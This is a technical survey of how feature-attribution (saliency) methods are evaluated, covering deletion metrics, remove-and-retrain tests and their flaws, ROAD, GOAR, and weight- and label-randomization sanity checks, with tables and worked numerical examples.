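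To check the metric, Zheng and colleagues took the maps of an established attribution method and replaced growing shares of them with noise, from none to all. A good metric should rank the versions from least to most noisy. For deletion of the top features, they report a rank correlation on which −1 means that the metric recovered this order exactly and +1 means that it reversed it:

| Metric | CIFAR-100, squared SmoothGrad | CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | Tiny-ImageNet, squared SmoothGrad | Tiny-ImageNet, Grad-CAM |
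|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain deletion | −0.68 | 0.81 | −0.69 | −0.97 |
| Retraining on the altered images | −0.66 | 0.99 | −0.83 | 0.63 |
| Random partial removal only | −1.00 | 0.20 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | −1.00 | −0.60 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The most striking results are for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. Plain deletion nearly reversed the order, so noisier maps tended to get better scores, while F-Fidelity got the order mostly right. In the other three columns, removing a random part of the top features was enough without further training. All four metrics recovered the order perfectly on both collections when the tester kept the top features and removed the rest. On film reviews, plain deletion did as well as F-Fidelity, so the problem is not equally serious everywhere.

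The check assumes that the original map was faithful enough for noise to make it worse. F-Fidelity also runs its test on the adapted copy, while the attributions describe the original model. Hase and colleagues had already criticized an earlier metric for using a separate evaluation model, because the resulting scores may not reflect faithfulness to the model that does the task. Random masks also differ somewhat from the masks in a deletion test. They leave scattered gaps, so a dense cluster of gaps over the dog's head may still fall outside what the adapted model was trained on.

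*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) proposes removing part of the information about each word instead of whole words. Language models represent each word as a long list of numbers, and the method randomly sets some of these to zero, more of them for words with higher attribution scores. Zhao and Aletras measured how often a metric scored a real attribution better than a random one for the same text. Averaged over five attribution methods, this share rose from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency, but choosing at random would give 0.5. Ties may explain some of the low figures, because the formulas treat every rise in the output as no change. Some of the attributions may also have been little better than random, and in that case the low figures would not show a flaw in the metrics.

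### A metric that resembles the methods it judges

Some attribution methods work by deleting features. Leave-one-out, the simplest, scores a word by deleting it and measuring the fall in the model's output. Ju and colleagues point out that the AOPC for a single deleted word is this same number. No method can score higher than leave-one-out on this test, because the test and the method make the same calculation. They argue that deletion tests in general use one attribution method as the ground truth for another, and so measure how similar the two methods are rather than faithfulness.

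They tested this on a film-review classifier with three attribution methods. Apart from leave-one-out, they used Marg, which replaces a word with likely alternatives from a language model, and HEDGE, which scores a group of words by replacing all the others with blank padding. They then varied how the metric altered the text:

| Method | Important words deleted: AOPC | Important words replaced with likely alternatives: AOPC | Unimportant words padded: area under the curve |
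|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | **0.541** | 0.378 | 0.896 |
| Marg | 0.477 | **0.391** | 0.874 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | **0.984** |

Higher is better in every column, and each method scores highest when the metric alters the text the same way the method does. The margin between Marg and leave-one-out in the middle column is small, and the metric in the last column differs in which words it alters as well as how it alters them. Still, anyone who publishes a new attribution method could make it score highest by choosing a suitable metric. The papers that introduced Marg and HEDGE used different metrics.

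Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use these tests to compare methods at all, because nobody can show that one way of altering the text is the faithful one. I think this goes slightly too far. If a user wants to know what happens when certain words are deleted, deleting them is the right test, and a method that predicts the result well should score highly. The mistake is treating that score as a general measure of faithfulness.

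Attribution methods also vary in how closely they resemble the deletion test. Samek and colleagues defended their result by saying that LRP distributes the output by a conservation rule unrelated to altering regions of the image. That is a fair answer to the charge of circularity, but it doesn't address the choice of fill-in or the use of off-distribution images. The circularity charge applies more strongly to LIME, because LIME fits its scores to the model's outputs on altered inputs.

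### Deletion tests in current use

By the mid-2020s these criticisms were well known. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes*, list the off-distribution problem and the metrics' resemblance to attribution methods among the reasons not to trust the usual metrics. For their own chest X-ray system, they measure how similar the attributions are before and after privacy protection and have a physician approve each explanation, though the physician is judging plausibility. Sarpong and Commey count sensitivity to the baseline and unrealistic altered inputs among the common failures of attribution methods themselves, and ask researchers to report the assumptions behind their results.

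Researchers still routinely use deletion tests. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) compared LIME, SHAP and Feature Ablation on 32 datasets, using two of the nine faithfulness metrics in the Quantus software library. One measures how well the attributions match the changes in output when features are altered. The other is selectivity, an image metric that they adapted to tables by treating each column as a pixel and replacing the columns one by one with a baseline value. Feature Ablation also removes or replaces features one at a time and measures the change in output, so it has the advantage that Ju and colleagues described.

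The tables raise a fill-in problem too. Pereira and colleagues encoded each category as a separate column of zeros and ones. If the baseline is zero, deleting the "married" column leaves a person with no marital status, which no real record would contain. They conclude that the quality of explanations seems to depend mainly on a dataset's complexity and the distribution of its features. But those properties also determine how strange a record looks after a deletion, so they may be partly affecting the metric rather than the explanations.

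## Deleting features and retraining the model

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a new model on the altered inputs to keep off-distribution inputs from distorting the deletion test. If all the training images have grey holes, a test image with grey holes is no longer off-distribution, so any loss of accuracy should come from the information the holes removed. They called the test RemOve And Retrain, or ROAR.

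### How ROAR works

1. Train a network on the original images and compute an attribution map for every image in the training set and the test set.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scored 10% of the pixels with the dataset's mean colour.
3. Train a new network with the same architecture from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Do this five times and take the average.
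4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.

An attribution method scores better when the new network's accuracy is lower. Hooker and colleagues compared every method with two pixel rankings that don't depend on the model. One was random, and the other came from a Sobel filter, a fixed formula that highlights edges.

The experiments used three photograph datasets: ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images; Birdsnap, with 47,386 images of birds; and Food 101, with 75,750 images of dishes. They tested 18 attribution methods, counting variants, and included a companion test that keeps the pixels ranked most important and removes the rest. The experiments required 540 altered datasets, with five networks trained on each.

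Retraining made an enormous difference. When Hooker and colleagues deleted a random 90% of the pixels, the original ImageNet network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. Networks trained on such images reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to classify the photographs was still there. The table gives the retrained networks' accuracy (%) after the removal of 90% of the pixels:

| Ranking used to remove pixels | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
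|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | 76.68 | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Sobel filter | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 12.40 | 8.34 |

The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did worse than choosing pixels at random, except that Guided Backpropagation slightly beat the random ranking when only 10% of the pixels were removed. Hooker and colleagues' table shows this exception, although they write that all three methods did worse at every fraction of pixels removed.

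SmoothGrad-Squared, applied here to the gradient, differs from ordinary SmoothGrad only in squaring the noisy maps before averaging them. VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy maps, did about equally well. Ordinary SmoothGrad did very badly. Removing 90% of the pixels by its ranking left accuracy on Birdsnap at 65.02%, hardly lower than with no removal.

If ROAR measures faithfulness, some of the most widely used attribution methods were worse than ranking features at random. Several later papers looked for flaws in ROAR instead.

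### The new model can use what the old one ignored

The attributions describe the original model, but the accuracy is measured on the retrained one. Suppose every input has four features, each equal to 1 or −1. Feature a is the label, b is always a copy of a, and c and d are coin flips. The original model predicts the sign of a + 0.1c, so it is always right and ignores b and d. A faithful attribution method therefore ranks a first and c second.

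Suppose we remove two features from every input by setting them to their average value, 0, and retrain. The faithful ranking removes a and c, but the new model predicts the label from b and is still right every time. A random ranking removes a and b together in one input out of six. The new model has to guess on those inputs and gets half of them wrong, so its accuracy is 11/12, or about 92%. Since lower accuracy is better in this test, the random ranking beats the faithful one, even though the original model uses almost nothing but a. Deleting a from the original model's input would have revealed that reliance.

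Photographs contain a lot of this kind of duplication, as the 63.53% accuracy from a random tenth of the pixels shows. Before the paper was published, a NeurIPS reviewer noted that ROAR does not test faithfulness to the original model (NeurIPS, 2019). The reviewer asked about a network that recognizes handwritten digits by a telltale patch in the corner. A faithful map would highlight the patch, but a network retrained without the patch could learn the digits themselves.

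Hooker and colleagues knew about redundancy. They removed several different fractions of the pixels because they expected accuracy to fall suddenly once the last redundant copy was gone. In the four-feature example, accuracy would collapse when b was removed after a, but we could not tell from the collapse which of the two the original model had used. Hooker and colleagues also argued that when accuracy does fall, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original model.

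Their check of ROAR on artificial data has a related weakness. They made inputs with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and ranked the other 12 first, as the worst possible attribution method would. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made this ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 had been removed, and they concluded that ROAR had correctly identified the ranking as bad.

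But all 16 features also contained the same random noise, in different amounts. A least-squares model, the kind used in this experiment, gives weight to the 12 "uninformative" features because it can use them to subtract the noise from the other four. So the original model did rely on them, and the fall in accuracy without retraining was at least partly a correct measurement. ROAR correctly identified which features carried information in the data, but it didn't measure which ones the original model used.

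### Features with negative scores

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, found another way for information to remain after features are deleted. ROAR removes the features with the highest attributions first, so those with large negative attributions remain until the end. Suppose a patch of fur adds 1 to a classifier's score for "wolf" and 3 to its score for "husky". The patch makes "wolf" less probable, so it gets a negative attribution for "wolf". But a new network can still use it to tell wolves from cats.

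Figures in Hooker and colleagues' table fit this explanation. On Birdsnap, networks reached 37% to 38% accuracy when trained on a random tenth of the pixels, 60.30% when trained on the tenth that Integrated Gradients scored lowest, and 62.64% when trained on the tenth it scored highest. Both ends of the ranking were much more informative than random pixels, so Integrated Gradients does badly if the test removes the top pixels, because the informative bottom ones remain, and well if the test keeps the top ones.

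Hooker and colleagues also ranked pixels by the absolute value of their scores, and all three well-known methods then did slightly better than random. The finding that these methods do worse than random therefore depends partly on how the tester treats negative scores.

### The shape of the hole can reveal the class

A retrained network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, called this class information leakage. They analysed it using mutual information, written I(A; B), which is the amount that knowing A tells us about B. Let C be the class, M the mask that records which pixels the tester removed, and x′ the altered image. Then

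$$\underbrace{I(x';C)}_{\text{evaluation outcome}} = \underbrace{I(C;x'\mid M)}_{\text{feature information}} + \underbrace{I(C;M)}_{\text{mask information}} - \underbrace{I(C;M\mid x')}_{\text{mitigator}}$$

The evaluation outcome is all the information about the class in the altered image, and it largely determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The feature information, which is the quantity the tester wants, is what the remaining pixels add for someone who already knows the mask. The mask information is what the positions of the holes reveal by themselves. The mitigator is what the mask would still add for someone who already has the altered image, so it is zero if the holes are plainly visible.

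Rong and colleagues give the example of a classifier that detects whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution method marks the object, and the tester removes it completely by painting over it in grey. But the retrained network still classifies every picture correctly, using the position of the grey area, so ROAR gives the attribution method the worst possible score.

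With two equally common classes, the label carries one bit of information. The background contains no information about the class, so the feature information is 0. The mask reveals the class, so the mask information is 1. The hole is visible, so the mitigator is 0, and the outcome is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the tester instead fills the hole so well that nobody can tell where it was, the mask would add a full bit for someone looking at the altered image. The mitigator is then 1, and the outcome is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. The new network can only guess, so the attribution method correctly gets the top score.

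Leakage was large in practice. Rong and colleagues trained a network on masks alone for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With masks from SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the full photographs. A separate network detected filled-in pixels with almost no errors, so the mitigator was close to zero. In a test that keeps the top pixels, leakage raises the score instead of lowering it, which favours explanations that encode the label.

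### Remove and Debias

Their fix, Remove and Debias (ROAD), makes the removed pixels harder to detect. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four that share a side with it each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones each have a weight of 1/12. If the side neighbours all have brightness 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the new value is 4 × 0.6/6 + 4 × 0.3/12 = 0.5. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, the program solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't learn to recognize exact averages. Rong and colleagues call this method noisy linear imputation.

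They tested it by ranking eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10 twice, once removing the most relevant pixels first and once removing the least relevant first. With the usual fixed fill-in and retraining, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.01, meaning no agreement. SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients was the worst of four related methods in one order and the best in the other. With the new fill-in, the correlation rose to 0.61.

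The new fill-in also made retraining nearly unnecessary. Rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least relevant were, compared with 0.15 and 0.09 for the fixed fill-in. ROAD therefore uses the original network, which cut the time to evaluate one attribution method from 3,903 seconds to 33. The computation needed for retraining had been a serious obstacle. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) reported ROAR results for CIFAR-10 but not for ImageNet, because testing eight methods at five fractions with three repetitions required too many training runs.

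The gain in consistency was less reliable on larger photographs. On Food 101, the correlation between the two removal orders rose from −0.26 to 0.26 with retraining, but fell from 0.32 to −0.03 without retraining, which is how ROAD works. Rong and colleagues explain that the methods' curves were often very close together on this dataset, so small differences could change the ranking.

ROAD also doesn't fully solve the off-distribution problem. On CIFAR-10, after ROAD removed and filled in the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad with Integrated Gradients scored highest, the original network was 24.55% accurate, while a retrained network reached 60.37%. At 10% removal, the gap was only about two points, so ROAD scores are easier to interpret for small removals.

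ROAD tests the original network without retraining it, so the network can't learn to use a duplicate of a deleted feature. But replacing a deleted pixel with an average of its neighbours can restore some of the information that the tester meant to remove. If the pixel was in the middle of a blue sky, for example, the average is almost exactly the same blue.

### Blurring a map improves its score

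Song, Cha and Seo (2026) found in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that blurring a saliency map usually improves its ROAR score. They start from the data processing inequality, a theorem which implies that blurring a map without using the model can lose information about the model but can't add any.

They prove that ROAR scores can improve even when all of that information is lost. Suppose an image has two pixels, each 0 or 1 at random, and the label equals the first pixel. Half the time the attribution map is (2, 1), which marks the first pixel as more important, and half the time it is (1, 2). Removing the higher-scored pixel leaves the first pixel in place only in the second case. A retrained model can be right every time in that case and half the time in the other, or 75% of the time overall.

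If we replace the two scores with their sum and a number slightly below it, both maps become (3, 2.9), so the result no longer depends on the original map. The tester then always removes the first pixel, the retrained model is right only 50% of the time, and the ROAR score improves.

This example is contrived, because whoever chose the transformation put the larger number on the pixel that holds the label. Blurring involves no such choice. Song and colleagues applied two simple filters to nine kinds of map, including baselines, on three image collections and at three removal fractions, which gave 81 comparisons per filter. The table counts how often the filtered map scored better than the original:

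| Test | Maximum of neighbouring scores | Gaussian blur |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 74 of 81 | 76 of 81 |
| ROAD | 76 of 81 | 78 of 81 |

ROAD was at least as sensitive as ROAR, since replacing the removed pixels differently doesn't change which pixels the tester removes. These are counts of average results, and some of the differences were small. Results for Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse, were inconclusive.

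The 81 comparisons alone don't prove that ROAR is wrong, because the theorem doesn't rule out that blurring really improves the maps. Averaging a noisy map may produce a better ranking of the pixels even though it adds no information, just as decoding a message makes it readable without adding anything.

A second experiment is harder to explain away. Song and colleagues removed either scattered random pixels or a single random rectangle of the same total area from photographs of birds, then retrained. Neither choice used the model. The resulting accuracies (%) were:

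| Share removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 75.56 | 72.69 | 70.99 | 67.72 | 61.95 |
| Random rectangle | 65.86 | 43.84 | 28.15 | 17.05 | 5.33 |

A network can reconstruct much of a bird from scattered pixels but not from a narrow border around a hole. ROAR therefore scores the random rectangle as a far better explanation than the random pixels, though neither contains any information about the model. Song and colleagues also found that the smoothness of the unfiltered maps' masks accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the collection and the fraction removed.

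This casts doubt on how Hooker and colleagues interpreted their best results. They noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels. Two conference reviewers had suggested testing a coarse method such as Grad-CAM, and one warned that ROAR might be biased by the style of the map. Later results fit that warning. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that Grad-CAM did slightly better than a more detailed method on CIFAR-10, and that smoothing the detailed maps closed the gap. SmoothGrad-Squared may still be a good attribution method, but we can't tell from its ROAR score how much of its success comes from smoothness.

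### Removing directions instead of pixels

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, object to removing whole pixels. Suppose two images from different classes differ by 3 in one pixel and by 4 in another. Either difference is enough to tell them apart, so the tester has to remove both pixels before accuracy falls. Now suppose we describe the same images with rotated axes, one of which points from the first image to the second. The images differ by 5 on that axis and by 0 on the other, so removing one number is enough. The ROAR result therefore depends on the axes used to describe the images.

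Removal is also all-or-nothing. In another of their examples, two images differ by 1 in the first pixel, by 2 in the second and by almost nothing in the third. One attribution method scores the pixels (1, 2, 0), matching the differences, and another scores them (2, 1, 0), reversing the order of the first two. Accuracy falls only after both pixels are removed, so the two methods do equally well on the test. Park and colleagues show that ROAD has the same two weaknesses.

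An alternative, GOAR, treats the attribution map as a direction and moves the whole image some distance the opposite way. This can produce an image unlike any real one, so a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise, brings it back towards the training data. The tester then retrains the classifier and, as the distance grows, counts the images it has misclassified at any distance so far.

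Park and colleagues tested ROAR, ROAD and GOAR on artificial data with 64 features, where they knew the direction that separated the two classes. They mixed increasing amounts of noise into the correct attribution. ROAR and ROAD each gave the same result at every noise level, while GOAR gave better scores to the more accurate versions. On Adult, a standard tabular dataset, they used an interpretable model to provide the known answers. The correlation between a test's scores and how well each attribution method identified the right top features was +0.97 for GOAR and −0.75 for ROAR.

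GOAR has its own bias, however, toward attributions that behave like gradients. Moving an image against its attribution makes sense if the attribution is a direction in which to change the image, as a gradient is, but less sense if the scores divide up the output, as those of Integrated Gradients do. In the artificial data, the right answer was parallel to the gradient, and on the real datasets the gradient and SmoothGrad consistently came out best. Park and colleagues also concede that removing pixels is acceptable if the goal is to rank pixels. Many users of saliency maps want such a ranking, and few of those looking at a chest X-ray would care whether the result depends on the choice of axes.

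### What a retraining score measures

ROAR measures how well a new model can classify the data once certain features are gone. Some users need this measurement, such as a hospital that wants to drop ten questions from a form. It should retrain without them because it will use the new model, not the old one. Redundancy is useful to know about in this case, since the hospital can safely drop a question if another one already contains its answer.

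A retraining score is only limited evidence of faithfulness. If accuracy doesn't fall, the attribution method may have marked useless features, or the new model may have found copies of useful ones or read the class from the mask. A large fall is better evidence, but only if it is larger than a mask of similar shape would cause by chance. Random pixels are too weak a control. A stronger one would give each image the mask of a different image, which is just as smooth but unrelated to what the model did with this one. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the smoothness of the maps alongside their ROAR scores. Training a network on the masks alone, as in Rong and colleagues' experiment, would show how much the masks reveal about the class.

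Cai and colleagues propose a test that stays closer to the original model. It keeps the top-scored features, removes the rest and retrains only the network's last layer. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training time, this is about 100 times faster than full retraining. The new model is also less able to exploit features that the old one ignored, because the earlier layers still extract the same patterns. The last layer could still learn to recognize the shape of a mask, though, so leakage remains possible.

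## Randomizing the model or its labels

Deletion and retraining tests change the input, whereas Adebayo and colleagues kept the input the same and changed the model. They reasoned that a saliency map that reflects what a network has learned should change when random numbers replace the learned weights. If the map stays the same, it can't be showing anything about those weights. The test needs no fill-in value and no outline of the right answer, and many researchers adopted it. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it among the metrics for fidelity.

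### A map made without a model

An edge detector marks where brightness changes sharply in an image. It uses no training data and no classifier, so its output can't explain a classifier's decision. Adebayo and colleagues compared edge maps of three photographs with saliency maps for Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet. Some of the saliency maps looked strikingly like the edge maps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation and its variants. When the researchers blacked out everything in a photograph except its edges, Guided Backpropagation produced much the same map.

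An edge map can look like a good explanation because the edges of a bird outline the bird. A viewer who knows that the network answered "bird" may take the outline for the reason, which Adebayo and colleagues describe as a risk of confirmation bias. But a network could be relying on edges, so an attribution map's resemblance to an edge map is a warning sign and not proof that the method failed. They had to change the network to find out whether the attribution maps depended on it.

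### Scrambling the weights and the labels

Adebayo and colleagues randomized weights in two ways. In cascading randomization, they gave the output layer new random weights, then the layer below it as well, and so on down to the input. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, after which nothing the network had learned was left. In independent randomization, they randomized one layer and kept the trained weights in all the others, which shows how much a map depends on each layer.

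The researchers ran a separate test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. They shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 7 might be labeled 2, and trained a network until its predictions matched the shuffled labels for more than 95% of the training set. The network could only do this by memorizing the labels, and on new images it did no better than guessing. If its maps match those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps can't be explaining how the images relate to the labels.

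They measured the similarity between two maps in four ways:

- Spearman rank correlation of the absolute scores. This compares how the two maps order the pixels, ignoring whether scores are positive or negative. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.
- Spearman rank correlation of the signed scores.
- Structural similarity (SSIM), which compares the average, the variation and the pattern of the two maps patch by patch.
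- The correlation between histograms of gradients, which record the directions of the edges in each part of a map.

To check these measures, they compared real maps of 50 photographs with random noise. Every average was within 0.005 of zero, so a high value does mean that two maps have something in common.

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map to add detail. Their maps stayed the same no matter how many layers were random. For a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays, the Guided Backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map for a network with completely random weights. With shuffled labels, Guided Backpropagation's maps changed visibly but still covered most of the digit.

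Other results depended on the similarity measure. After several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized, the maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient × input still showed the shape of a bird. The correlation of absolute scores and both image-based measures stayed high, but the correlation of signed scores fell to zero almost immediately. Grad-CAM passed, but not by every measure. By SSIM on Inception v3, its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of Guided Backpropagation.

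### Keeping the signs

The bird remains visible because of the multiplication by the input. Suppose an image has three pixels with brightness 0, 0.2 and 0.9, and two random networks have the unrelated gradients (2, −1, 1) and (−3, 2, −1). Gradient × input gives (0, −0.2, 0.9) for the first network and (0, 0.4, −0.9) for the second. If we ignore the signs, both maps rank the pixels from darkest to brightest, so their rank correlation is 1. If we keep the signs, the maps rank the pixels in opposite orders, and the correlation is −1. Over many random gradients, the signed correlations average about zero.

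Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, raised this objection before the main paper appeared. They were responding to an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which reported that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. Their note attributed this result to the use of absolute values and the inclusion of pixels whose scores are zero for any network. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero, and nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. These shared zeros inflate the rank correlation. If half the entries in two lists of random positive numbers are zero in the same places, the correlation is above 0.8.

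Sundararajan and Taly repeated the cascading test on 50 MNIST images:

| Scores compared | Correlation after randomization |
|---|---|
| Absolute scores, all pixels | Nearly 1.0 |
| Absolute scores, non-black pixels only | About 0.4 |
| Signed scores, all pixels | 0.0 |

The 0.4 correlation also comes from the input. Multiplying the same image by two random vectors gave results whose absolute values had an average correlation of 0.424, so no method that multiplies by the input could be expected to produce a much lower correlation.

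Integrated Gradients therefore passes if we compare its signed scores and fails if we compare pictures that show only the size of the scores. Adebayo and colleagues report both results in their main paper. Which result matters depends on what the user sees. Someone looking at a heat map without signs could easily mistake a random network's map for a trained one's. Sundararajan and Taly recommend showing positive and negative scores separately and agree that careless pictures can lose information. They also say that their reply doesn't show that the method is trustworthy.

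Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured how much the multiplication contributes by leaving it out. With Inception and photographs, SSIM between the original and randomized maps was almost half as large without it. They then repeated the test using BERT, a language model, to classify sentences as positive or negative. The median similarity between the original and randomized maps was close to zero with or without the multiplication. A word's score in BERT is a sum over all the numbers that represent the word. Positive and negative contributions cancel, so little of the input's own pattern survives. The same attribution method can therefore seem insensitive to the model on photographs and sensitive to it on text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues checked their averages on only ten inputs, but the explanation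 doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

### The choice of task

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the choice of images can also make a good method fail. An MNIST image contains a digit on an empty background. A trained network relies on the digit, and a random network may respond to it too, because the image contains nothing else. A correct map would then highlight the digit for both networks, and the similarity would not be evidence against the method. The same could happen with ImageNet photographs, which often show a single centred object.

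They describe the problem with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. It has four variables: the task T, the image X, the choice M between a trained and a random model, and the resulting map S. The image and the model both affect the map, so there are arrows X → S and M → S. The task affects which images appear and what the trained model learns, which adds T → X and T → M. The tester wants to measure the effect of M on S, but the two are also connected through the task, by the path M ← T → X → S. In causal terms, the task is a confounder. Yona and Greenfeld's remedy is to take several tasks into account:

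$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big( S(x; M_t) - S(x; M') \big) \cdot \Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here M_t is a model trained on task t, and M′ is a random model. If the sum includes only ordinary tasks, this is the original test.

The graph is less convincing than the MNIST example because the test compares two maps of the same image, and holding the image fixed already blocks the path through X. The practical point still holds without the graph, since a trained model's map depends on its task, and on some tasks a trained and a random model will respond to the same pixels.

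Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks on which the two should differ:

- Half digits. They deleted half of the digit in about half of the MNIST images and trained a network to tell altered images from whole ones.
- Added shapes. They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to identify the shape and another the digit, each with 99% accuracy.
- Paired images. They placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. The network reached about 77% accuracy.

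Both the gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed. In the espresso example, the trained network's maps highlighted only the espresso, while the random network's maps covered both photographs.

These results show that Guided Backpropagation's maps can depend on what a network has learned, though Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye and gave no similarity scores. Even if the method succeeds on special tasks, someone debugging an ImageNet classifier would still get a map that a random network could have produced. The objection would excuse that failure only if the trained and random networks depended on the same pixels, which Yona and Greenfeld didn't show for ImageNet. They conclude instead that if both methods can pass, the test may be too weak to help anyone choose between them.

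### Noise gets the best score

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) started from a conflict between two tests. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did badly on cascading randomization. But they clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients on a deletion test that replaced the 30 highest-scored patches with blurred copies.

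The conflict alone doesn't show which test is at fault. The result of a deletion test depends on the fill-in value, and Binder and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is not a perfect criterion. Several of them had also helped to develop LRP, so they had a reason to doubt a test on which it does badly. But their main argument doesn't rely on the deletion test. It follows from the formula for SSIM, which for two patches A and B from the same place in two maps is

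$$\text{SSIM} = \underbrace{\frac{k_1 + 2 m_A m_B}{k_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2}}_{\text{similarity of averages}} \times \underbrace{\frac{k_2 + 2c}{k_2 + v_A + v_B}}_{\text{similarity of patterns}}$$

In this formula, m is the average score in a patch, v is the variance, and c is the covariance, which measures how much the scores in the two patches rise and fall together. k₁ and k₂ are small constants. Suppose both variances are 1 and k₂ is 0.0009. If the covariance is 0.5, the second factor is 1.0009 / 2.0009, or about 0.5. If the covariance is 0, the factor is 0.0009 / 2.0009, or about 0.0004, so the whole product is nearly zero.

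Binder and colleagues prove that, as long as the covariance isn't negative, SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero. Low similarity is the best result on the randomization test, and maps of random noise have zero covariance. An attribution method that ignored the model and returned fresh random numbers would therefore do almost perfectly. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for rank correlation and mean squared difference. Adebayo and colleagues' own check had in effect shown this, since the similarity between real maps and random noise was close to zero.

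A tester could expose a method that returns random maps by running it twice on the same network, because the two maps would differ. This wouldn't work for the gradient, which gives the same map every time. In deep ReLU networks, however, the gradient varies so erratically across the input that its statistics resemble noise. Changing the weights produces another erratic map that is nearly uncorrelated with the first. The low similarity then reflects both the new weights and the roughness of the maps, and the test can't separate these causes.

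The gradient may still be faithful, because if small changes to the pixels have erratic effects on the output, an accurate map of those effects will look erratic too. The theorem shows only that a rough map will tend to score better than a smooth one on this test, whichever is more faithful.

### What should stay the same

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map shouldn't change completely when only the upper layers are randomized. Suppose the lower layers of a network compute h = x₁ + x₂ and ignore x₃, and the top layer outputs 3h. The gradient is (3, 3, 0). If randomization changes the top weight from 3 to −0.5, the gradient becomes (−0.5, −0.5, 0). The score for x₃ should be zero both times, because x₃ never reaches the top layer. The two maps also rank the features identically by absolute value, so a test that compares these rankings would make a perfectly accurate method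 seem to ignore the model.

They illustrated this with VGG-16, an image network, by keeping the layers up to the twelfth and randomizing the rest. Both before and after randomization, the surface of a lake and the grass on a golf course had low scores in the LRP maps, while the outline of a fish and a flagstick stood out.

Features that strongly activate the trained lower layers also tend to remain influential after the layers above are randomized. Suppose one group of units has activations at least ten times as large as those in another group of the same size. Binder and colleagues' second theorem implies that, when the weights above both groups are random, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of matching a positive contribution from the stronger one.

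Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, preserve even more of the signal. If a layer multiplies x by 0.2, the result with the skip connection is x + 0.2x = 1.2x. If a random weight of −0.1 replaces the 0.2, the result is 0.9x, so most of the signal is unaffected. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of ResNet-34, a network with skip connections, its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes remained strongly correlated with the original ones. The LRP map hardly changed either, as it should when the scores it explains stay so similar.

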